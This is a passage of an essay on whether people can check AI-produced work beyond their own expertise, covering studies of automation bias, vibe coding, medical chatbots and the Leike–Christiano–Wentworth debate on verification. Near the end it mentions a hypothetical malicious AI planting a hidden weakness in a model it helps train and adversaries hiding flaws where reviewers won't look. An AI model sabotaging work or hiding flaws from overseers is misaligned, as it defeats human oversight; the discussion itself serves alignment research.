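Without the AI, the least experienced readers dismissed harmless spots as often as the most experienced ones. But when the AI disagreed, the least experienced readers lost confidence in that judgement, while the most experienced did not. Following the AI also helped the inexperienced readers a lot, because they missed nearly a third of the real aneurysms by themselves and none with it. The study had only three readers at each level, and Kim and colleagues had first shown them five correct AI findings to build their trust.

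Experience gave less protection in a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, that fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

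Experience may matter more in radiology because reading scans gives radiologists practice at the same distinction the experiments tested. Most of the programmers also had between one and ten years of experience, which may be too narrow a range to show much difference. None of these experiments included anyone like the shop owner. Even the least experienced radiologists were qualified doctors, so we can learn little from the results about how a complete outsider would do.

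### Knowing that code may be faulty

People who cannot check AI-written code often know that it may be bad. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting an AI, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code. They tended to agree that it was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right while behaving wrongly.

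This awareness does not replace the ability to check the work. Knowing that six programs in ten are insecure might make a person more cautious about using any of them, but it won't help her tell which ones are secure.

The groups differed more in their reported habits. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and about 45% of the novices said they often did. The only people who said they never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to say they sometimes gave up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the AI's code.

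These are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. The answers are also not entirely consistent, because the groups did not differ significantly when asked whether they tested or reviewed code carefully. The difference in checking seems to come more from practice than from job title. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, experience group no longer predicted how often people checked. Those who coded more without AI checked more often.

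The survey did not establish what respondents meant by checking. All three groups tended to agree that they usually run the code once to see if it works. Running each of the four booking programs once would sort them into the shop owner's two groups.

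## Wishes that people cannot state because they lack the expertise

A shop owner asks an AI for a booking system. She doesn't mention card numbers, and she couldn't say what keeping them safe involves. The AI writes an insecure program, and she approves it. If she has no wish about the card numbers, the program fully meets her request and she is right to approve it. Whether she has such a wish depends on what counts as having one.

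A person can have a wish definite enough to be met without being able to say beforehand what it is or recognise when it has been fulfilled. Any one of these three can occur without the other two, although people tend to assume that someone who wants a thing can both state it and recognise it.

A manager asks an AI for a plan to make his customers' experience 20% better. His request is fluent and includes a number, but nothing determines what would count as 20% better, so no plan could clearly succeed, and he could not tell whether one had.

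A baker looking for a name for her new shop rejects forty suggestions within seconds and accepts the next one. She would give the same answers tomorrow. But she couldn't have described the name beforehand, and she may not have wanted any particular sort of name until she heard some. It is hard to tell whether she recognised what she already wanted or decided what she wanted as she listened.

A man orders an elm from a nursery because his grandmother had one by her gate. He can't tell an elm from a beech, and could describe either only as a tree that loses its leaves in winter. His wish is still definite. If the nursery sends a beech, he hasn't got what he wanted, even if he enjoys it for the rest of his life.

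### What "make it secure" asks for

The shop owner is like the man with the elm. Suppose she had added "and make it secure" to her request, and those words meant only what she pictures, perhaps a padlock symbol in the browser and a long password. A program with both would then meet her wish even if a stranger could read her customer list. She would reject that interpretation of her request as soon as someone told her about the stranger.

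Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) explains how a person can ask for more than she has in mind. Putnam, a philosopher, could not tell elms from beeches. He wrote that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but he was still talking about elms when he said "elm".

Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. His double on that planet is identical to him molecule for molecule. The two men have the same thoughts when they say "elm", but they are talking about different trees. So a speaker's state of mind can't determine which trees the word applies to.

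Putnam explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Only some speakers can tell whether a thing is an elm or a piece of gold, and everyone else relies on them when using the word. Someone who wears a gold ring may care a great deal that it is gold, but she doesn't need to know how to test it. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

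On this account, "secure" in the shop owner's request means roughly what security engineers would count as secure. Her request therefore includes the hidden security rules that Deng and colleagues described, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, even though she has never heard of them. She wants something definite, but she cannot specify it or tell whether she has got it.

Some philosophers deny that a person can think about something she can't tell apart from other things. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* traces Putnam's disagreement with the philosopher Gareth Evans to such a "principle of discrimination", which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. Someone on Evans's side might say that the shop owner has no wish about password storage, only a wish for whatever competent engineers would approve. The same programs would satisfy either wish, except where the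 engineers are wrong.

Putnam's account also covers cases in which no expert yet knows the answer. In 1750 no chemist could have distinguished water from an imaginary liquid that tasted the same but had a different composition, yet Putnam held that "water" already applied only to H₂O. Speakers used the word to mean the same liquid as the one in their lakes, and it can take scientists a long time to find out which liquids are the same. If "secure" works like this, a program with an undiscovered flaw is already insecure, and an owner who asked for a secure program has not received one.

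But security is only partly like water, whose nature chemists discover. Engineers also have to decide how much protection is enough, and they decide differently for a bank and a barber's shop.

### Choices that her wish does not settle

An AI building a booking system for a business owner has to decide what happens when someone types a wrong password five times. Locking the account stops a thief who is guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone lock out a customer by typing wrong passwords on purpose. Engineers might agree on both effects and still be unable to tell the AI what to do, because the answer depends on whether the owner would rather lose a few bookings or accept a slightly higher risk of theft. She can't tell the AI which she prefers because she has never heard of this trade-off.

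Her wish is incomplete on this point, though sometimes another of her wishes will fill the gap. If she has told the AI that her older customers give up when a website is awkward, it has a reason not to lock accounts. Otherwise it has to choose for her. It could try to work out what she would want after long and careful thought, but the narrow approach was meant to avoid that.

When experts disagree, a layperson's wish may or may not be definite. If two engineers disagree about whether a particular attack would work, one of them is wrong, and her wish is as definite as a wish for water was in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of. She would still have to decide whom to believe. If they disagree about how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent the attack, they may both have all the facts right, and deferring to experts then gives her no answer. She might not be able to tell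 which kind of disagreement it is.

If her wish doesn't favour either choice, her approval can't be evidence that the AI chose correctly. She may like the lockout rule or find it annoying, but she had no earlier wish about it.

### Wishes based on a mistaken picture of the world

The man who wants an elm knows little about elms, but he is right that they exist. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) deals with wishes about things that the person may have got wrong. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, models a person as someone with a picture of the world, made up of variables *X*, and a function *u* that describes how good she thinks each state of those variables is. She chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value,

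E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)].

Most of the variables people care about are latent, which means that people infer them from what they see and hear. One example is whether a smiling friend is really happy. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, so what they value depends on facts they may never learn. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, and never find out.

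Problems arise when a variable in someone's picture of the world corresponds to nothing real. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's picture may predict badly, because the picture is wrong. If the AI uses a more accurate picture, that picture contains no ghosts, so the wish no longer refers to anything.

The shop owner might have a wish like this about her customer list. Suppose she thinks it is a single file on the computer in her back room and asks the AI to make sure it never leaves that computer. In fact, the list has been on a rented server since the AI built the system, with copies in the backups. The AI cannot make it true that the list has never left her computer.

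Her wish is easier to repair than the wish about ghosts. She presumably wants the file on her own computer so that strangers can't read it, and good access rules can keep strangers out of a server too. Wentworth also thinks many of people's concepts refer to something real. Even an alien with very different ideas could notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one reveals something about the rest. But he knew of no good general way to say which parts of a person's picture of the world correspond to which real things.

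People already have ways of dealing with the discovery that a wish rests on a false belief. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might drop a wish that involved them, or honour the dead in some other way. An AI that quietly replaces a mistaken wish with a sensible one makes that decision for them.

Wentworth considered letting people approve the AI's actions instead of judging the outcomes, and concluded that this would not solve the problem. People would have to predict what the actions would do, and they might have no concept of some actions, just as a premodern thinker would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

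### Describing a program without the vocabulary

Researchers can test how well people state a wish by giving them a definite goal and using a computer to check whether the result meets it. Feldman and Anderson (2024) did this in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future* with 67 undergraduates who had no formal programming experience. Each student saw examples of a small program's inputs and intended outputs, then described the program in plain English to Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote the code. Automatic tests checked whether the code worked. The students still had to spot the pattern in the examples, but their main task was to put it into words.

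On average, the non-programmers solved 1.4 of their 4 problems. Beginners who had taken one programming course, studied in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), solved 2.6 of 4. The non-programmers tried hard. One submitted 90 descriptions and solved two problems, and another submitted 42 and solved none.

Even the successes were partly luck. When Feldman and Anderson gave each successful description to another model 20 times, the model produced correct code only 42% of the time on average. In a survey afterwards, 28 students mentioned trouble with wording. One thought there must be "a formula or computer language" they needed to know. Others were surprised that they couldn't swap everyday synonyms such as "group" and "set", which have different technical meanings in programming.

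One problem, counting the "&" symbols in a list, can be described entirely in ordinary English. Ten of the eleven students who attempted it succeeded on the first try. Their descriptions were more reliable than those of the students who had taken a course.

Codex is long out of date, and current models are much better at understanding clumsy descriptions. That would fit Anthropic's finding that programming background made little difference to people's success with Claude Code. But the examples in this experiment contained everything the program had to do, so no student failed by leaving out a requirement they had never heard of. People who write their own requests also have to decide how much to specify, and *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), an essay on programming with AI, notes that they have trouble finding the right level of abstraction.

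### Criteria that change during grading

Experts can't always state their wishes in advance either. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners who had built software with language models. An AI model had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and written a sentence about each. The practitioners graded its answers as good or bad, while a tool wrote automatic checks meant to match their grades.

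The nine participants' criteria changed as they saw more answers, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad answers. Participants also reinterpreted their original criteria. Two had at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the AI sometimes kept a hashtag and sometimes gave only the name, and began to wonder which to allow. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

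All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the AI to leave Nike out altogether, and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool wrote the same check for both, which only looked for the symbol. The check's results matched the grades of the participant who wanted Nike listed, but not the other's.

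In the question about hashtags, the participants seem to have discovered that they hadn't decided what they wanted. The change over proper nouns is more of a problem for the argument from checking, because the participants relaxed their standard after seeing the AI's output. If they then approve its answers, their approval is evidence that it met the relaxed standard, not their original one.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because the criteria depended on which answers people were grading. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see which mistakes are common. The study is too small to show whether the criteria would stop changing, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had set.

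### The public and medical chatbots

Seeking medical advice tests how well people describe a problem and how well they recognise a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of people with medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now well behind current models, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control group, searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

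When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with odds 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

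Some of the correct answers disappeared because the models never suggested them during the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full description | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. All the details were in the description participants had read, so they probably didn't know which ones mattered.

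Participants also left out correct answers that the models had suggested. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. Part of this drop occurred because people listed fewer conditions than the models had suggested, an average of 1.33 against 2.21. But they also chose among the suggestions little better than at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested.

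The models also made mistakes that a layperson would have trouble catching. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were acting out written cases, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Later tests of newer systems didn't include members of the public, so they don't show whether the gap between models and their users has closed. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

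OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in cases written by clinicians. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the description mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms. So how patients describe their situation could still greatly affect the advice they get.

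### How an AI can fill the gaps

When a request is incomplete, an AI can ask about what is missing, follow the default that experts recommend, guess and tell the person what it guessed, or show them some alternatives. Each option leaves the person something to judge.

Asking works well when the person knows the answer but didn't think to mention it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks for such details. When someone wanted to understand a test result, for example, it asked about recent infections, surgeries or injuries. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary version of Gemini, which asked nothing in 90% of its first replies. They found the one that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about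 which to use next time.

These ratings measure how satisfied people felt, and Sayres and colleagues did not test whether the advice was correct. People also have to notice the questions. With an earlier version that gave longer answers, only one participant in ten answered any of them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

The shop owner could answer a question about locking accounts if the AI explained what would happen to her customers. She would then weigh lost bookings against the risk of theft, which she can do better than an engineer. But she would have to trust the AI to describe the consequences correctly, and she couldn't tell whether it had left out a more important question.

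The AI may help by adjusting its language to what she knows. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 participants rated ordinary answers and answers adapted to the level of expertise they had reported. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adapted ones. But an answer that is easier to follow is not necessarily more accurate, and a simplified one may leave out the detail that would have worried her.

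Expert defaults suit a request like "make it secure", where specialists largely agree and the person asking wants what the specialists would choose. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that takes people through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, so that patients don't have to work out which symptoms matter. In simulated conversations, the chatbot had the right flowchart among its top three choices 95.3% of the time and followed the flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy. Real patients may be harder to guide. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models simulating the participants, the models did better than the humans had, and their results were only weakly related to the humans' results.

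When an AI relies on a default, the person it works for must still be able to notice that her case is unusual. A booking system that shows customers' names to all staff by default may be fine for a hairdresser but wrong for a psychotherapist, because a name on the therapist's list reveals that the person is in therapy. The therapist knows this, but she may not know that the software shows the names to all staff.

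An AI can also go ahead on its best guess and tell the person what it assumed. *IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) describes a system that writes code and then explains in plain language how it understood the request, so that non-programmers can correct it without touching the code. The user has to be able to tell whether the explanation matches what she wanted, and has to trust that the code matches the explanation.

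People are probably best at checking guesses about themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that builds a profile of a person's interests from papers they select and proposes ways to tailor its report, which they can edit. An early tester said the profile captured what they had in mind "but haven't expressed". In later interviews, 21 users found 73% of the assistant's profiles, proposals and reports satisfactory. They also identified nine kinds of mistake, such as profiles that overstated their expertise and proposals that drifted away from their question. AI judges predicted the users' ratings no better than always guessing the most common rating.

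A researcher will notice when a profile credits her with knowledge she doesn't have. The shop owner lacks the knowledge to judge a note about how her system stores passwords, and she may not read it at all. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources and found that people who vibe code often skip testing or leave the checks to the AI tool. A disclosure also doesn't help her if it is somewhere she never looks, like the code comment about the missing password check that Deng and colleagues found.

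Showing alternatives suits people like the baker, who can recognise a good name but not describe one. It can also help people find out what their criteria are. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria. But people can't always see how the alternatives differ. Two booking systems may look the same on the screen but store card numbers differently.

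Wentworth describes an extreme case in which an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a remote country. Unless the pictures show it, she will rank that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If some pictures show mass graves, probably in news reports, and she ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported.

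The person choosing has to see the difference that matters to her, and she may need the AI to point it out. To help the shop owner choose between two programs, an AI could demonstrate that a stranger can open the customer list in one but not the other. She would understand this without reading any code, but the AI could only show her flaws it had already found.

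## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

If an AI finds that a stranger can open the shop owner's customer list by editing a web address, she can confirm this in a minute by editing the address herself, even though she could never have found the flaw. Defenders of narrow targets can answer the objection by saying that a great deal of work is like this, and that people can check much more than they can do.

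7. Checking a piece of work is generally easier than doing it.
8. So people can check much of the work that they could not have done themselves.
9. So AI can produce work beyond its principals' abilities, and they will still be able to tell whether it met their wishes.

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended premise 7 with everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Football fans can tell which team is winning, although few of them could play at that level. People compare smartphones they could never build, and companies spend far less time assessing their employees' work than the employees spend doing it.

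Leike also pointed to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate review committees still agree on 77% of decisions, but NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of papers, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Chance can't explain why the committees agreed 94% of the time about accepting the highest-rated papers. But their agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees may miss the same mistake.

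### Multiplying and factoring

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. Anyone who remembers long multiplication can confirm this on paper in a few minutes. Finding the two numbers by the simplest method, dividing by each prime in turn, takes more than 8,000 divisions.

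The difference grows with the size of the number. Cook reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu found the two prime factors of a 260-digit number in September 2026. The search would have taken one graphics processor about 4,900 days. A laptop can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second.

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a number has a factor greater than 1 and below some limit is a question in NP, because anyone given such a factor can check it with one division. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long search but checking a full grid is trivial. The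 paper adds that some other tasks take almost as much effort to check as to solve.

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, although no one has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for many problems.

John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people infer too much from NP problems. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so he wrote that it shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

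### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can correctly determine whether a program halts for every possible program.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a method, *H*, existed, someone could write a program *D* that reads another program's code, uses *H* to predict whether that program halts when it runs on its own code, and does the opposite. If *H* predicts that the program halts, *D* runs for ever, and if *H* predicts that it runs for ever, *D* stops. When *D* runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

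Several commenters objected that Wentworth had compared two different tasks, writing one program and judging every program. For example, a program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as it is to write.

One of them suggested a better example, a semiprime, which is a number with exactly two prime factors. Making one only requires multiplying two large primes. But if someone receives only the product, nobody knows a quick way for them to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it. For a 260-digit number, that is the search that took 4,900 days of computing. This example compares making a number with checking that same number, and checking is far harder.

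### Sending work back

In the same discussion, Christiano defended the ordinary view that checking work is easier than doing it. He thought most people believe this because of everyday experience, not because of NP. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it may be harder than making it, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. They can ask instead for a program that obviously halts. They need to be able to recognise some good programs, but they don't need to be able to judge every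 possible one.

Websites already do something similar. As one commenter noted, it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless. So most sites make visitors use a simpler format, in which harmful code is much easier to rule out.

Sending work back helps when the judge can see that something is unclear. The shop owner saw nothing unclear about her booking system, which took bookings and payments as expected. She could reject any program whose code she doesn't understand, but then she would reject every program. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a useful kind of strictness, in which a verifier rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most some small share, τ, of the right ones. This means making the false acceptance rate *f* as low as possible while keeping *t*, the share of good work approved, at 1 − τ or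 higher. Rejecting every program would reduce the owner's *f* to zero, but it would also reduce her *t* to zero because she would approve no good work.

Christiano accepted that someone could hide a subtle fault in a program that looks obviously right, but argued that a judge who misses the fault can still recognise it once someone points it out. He thought that it may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but that it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. People could therefore ask one AI to look for faults in another's work. Leike similarly said in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that if a language model pointed out possible bugs in a large program, it would be much easier for him to judge whether each one was real than to find it himself.

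For evidence, Christiano looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. He asked for examples of vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm even with an explanation.

### One flaw and no flaws

Another commenter replied that people need to know whether a program is secure, and confirming flaws one at a time doesn't show them that. The AI reports a problem, the person fixes it, and the AI reports another. When the reports stop, the program may be secure, or it may still have flaws that the AI can't find.

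One example is enough to prove that there is a flaw, but to show that there is none, a judge has to rule out every place where one might be. The shop owner's wish partly requires this second kind of proof, because she wants there to be no way for a stranger to read the card numbers. A critic that finds three flaws can show her that her wish has not come true, but it can't show her that it has, which is what premise 9 requires.

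Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no", rather than every "yes" as in NP, has evidence that can be checked quickly. One commenter described the question "Is this plan free of hidden messages?" as closer to co-NP than to NP, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains none.

A simple model of searching shows how the cost of checking depends on how sure the judge wants to be. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, supposes that if a piece of work contains a flaw, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

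1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. If κ is five minutes, a 90% chance of finding the flaw takes 11.5 minutes and a 99% chance takes 23 minutes. No amount of time gives certainty. Suppose the judge begins with a 30% suspicion that the work contains a flaw. After 11.5 minutes without finding one, she should lower that to about 4%.

For an insecure password table, the shop owner's κ is practically infinite, so finding nothing gives her no reason to be less suspicious.

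Wentworth thought reviewing seems easy only because no one expects reviewers to catch everything. He said almost no one would consider themselves competent to review a paper if missing a mistake carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that no one would be competent to write papers under that penalty either. He argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem, as with fraud.

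How reassuring that is depends on how much harm a missed problem can do. A company that catches one dishonest supplier in three may do well enough, because the risk of being caught deters the others. But if a shop owner learns of only two out of three security holes, a thief can still use the third to steal customers' card numbers.

### Flaws that no one recognises

Wentworth also doubted that anyone could learn much from a shortage of counterexamples. If people can't confirm a flaw even after hearing a correct explanation of it, they will think the explanation is wrong and won't report a counterexample. He suggested looking at juries instead. He took their unreliability as a sign that jurors sometimes can't follow when one lawyer points out a real fault in the other's case. Someone else replied that jurors may just not understand, or not accept, the criteria the court gives them.

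Christiano answered that people can look for less extreme cases. If some flaws are impossible to confirm, others should take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. In software, a sceptic doesn't need to follow the explanation, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can attack the system and show the result.

This seems right for many security flaws, and it covers the shop owner's customer list. It works less well where nobody can demonstrate the flaw. If an AI critic reports that her system scrambles passwords with an outdated method, an attacker might need a stolen copy of the database and a week of computing to prove it, and she might not understand the result.

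In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that he and Christiano probably disagree mainly about how easy it is to check solutions. He believes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice the flaw, so the manufacturer has no reason to fix it. A commenter had the opposite experience and mostly found clever ideas when he learned more about popular products.

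Leike described the same mechanism in the market for nutritional supplements. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement contains what its label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality supplements often flood the market. He treats such products as exceptions, while Wentworth thinks they are the norm. Neither measured how common they are. Wentworth gives another reason to distrust everyday experience. People mostly delegate work they can check, so the examples that come to mind are the ones that are easy to check.

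### Evidence that comes with the work

Someone who makes a semiprime knows its two factors. If she hands them over with the number, the other person can easily check it by multiplying them and running a quick test that each is prime. One commenter thought Wentworth's example went wrong because the programmer gave no support for the claim that the program halts. If the judge demands a proof and sends back any that is too hard to follow, checking stays easy there too.

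How hard work is to check depends on what the judge receives as well as on the task. A number may take years to check on its own but only a second if it comes with its factors. In mathematics and some programming, a proof checker can check the work mechanically.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how people used AI models to settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm, that had been open for nearly 15 years. The result is a counterexample, so a single case was enough, and they could confirm it with computer algebra. Verification still took 11 conversations and about twelve and a half hours of waiting for the models' answers. According to the paper, checking can be a lot of work and needs its own kind of expertise, but it was far less work than producing the proof from scratch would have been.

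But the producer can hand over evidence only if it exists. A careful programmer may write a secure booking system without having anything like a proof that it is secure. If the shop owner rejects every program that lacks one, she may never get her booking system.

### Mistakes and traps

Leike gave signatures as an exception to his principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Checking is hard because forgers study what the checker looks for.

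Christiano thought much the same about software. An attacker can put all his effort into hiding one flaw, while the defender has to look everywhere. Accidental mistakes tend to turn up in familiar places, so an experienced reviewer knows where to start, but an attacker will put a flaw where that reviewer is least likely to look.

In Leike's example, a malicious AI writes code for training another model and secretly manipulates the source of random numbers, which is enough to plant a hidden weakness in the finished model. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will miss the flaw.

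Wentworth thought that sending work back offers little protection against such an opponent, who is looking for work that the judge will feel sure about. Each rejection may also help the opponent by showing him what the judge can see. Asking for evidence works better. For example, the factors of a number prove that it is a semiprime, no matter who supplies them.

### How long experts take to check

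*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on premise 7 for ordinary professional work. It collected realistic tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing an AI's version took an expert 109 minutes, a little over a quarter as long. Lijo calculates that an expert who reviews every output can therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast as without AI, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

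That supports premise 7, but the reviewers spent the 109 minutes only ranking unlabelled pieces of work against each other, and experts agreed on the ranking just 71% of the time. Making sure a piece of work contains no serious mistake would presumably take longer.

People can also make checking look quick by doing less of it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

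Results from AI models also support premise 7, though less clearly than they seem to. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones to score higher at judging.

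Even when checking a piece of work takes less time than doing it, people may not have enough time to check everything. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a better AI lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, but someone still has to check each paper separately. An expert who can review four reports in the time it takes to write one will fall behind if forty arrive in that time.

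Premise 8 does not follow from any of this. Patwardhan and colleagues compared how long doing and checking take for people who can do both. Checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard for someone without the skills. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that for a question with a definite answer, checking can't be harder than solving, because the judge can always solve the problem and compare answers. A security engineer can check work that way, but the shop owner can't, because she doesn't know how to solve the problem.

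### Code, statistics and strategy

Most real work contains some parts that are easier to check than to produce and others that are not.

Anyone can see whether a program runs and takes bookings, which is much easier than writing it. A reported bug is also easier to confirm than to find, especially if someone can reproduce it on screen. But Christiano himself said that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. A programmer can stick to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to check whatever methods the programmer chose.

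Reading code can be slow even for experts. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) claims that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's reasoning. This is an opinion, and GDPval's figures suggest the opposite for professional work in general. Leike thought that if a reviewer can't safely run a program, rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Automated tests help, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) warns that they may not suit the user's expertise.

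Now suppose the shop owner asks an AI whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and it reports a 30% reduction. Someone with the data and the code can rerun the calculation in minutes. If a critic says the AI counted cancelled appointments as kept, the owner can look up a few cancellations to check.

It is harder to tell whether the AI chose the right method. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a person who couldn't have done the analysis can't decide whether an exponential or a logistic curve is right for a process. Judging the choice often takes even more skill than making it, since it is easier to avoid a plausible mistake than to spot one. The 30% may also have another cause. Customers who give the shop their phone number might be more reliable anyway, and the owner could well think of that before a statistician does. But no one can easily rule out other such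 causes.

Additional evidence would help with some of this. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* suggests that an AI processing data could supply a short file describing its main steps, such as how it handled missing values. A complete record of its attempts would also be useful. If the AI tried twenty ways of analysing the reminders and reported the one with the largest effect, the final analysis could look sound, and a checker would need the record to see the problem.

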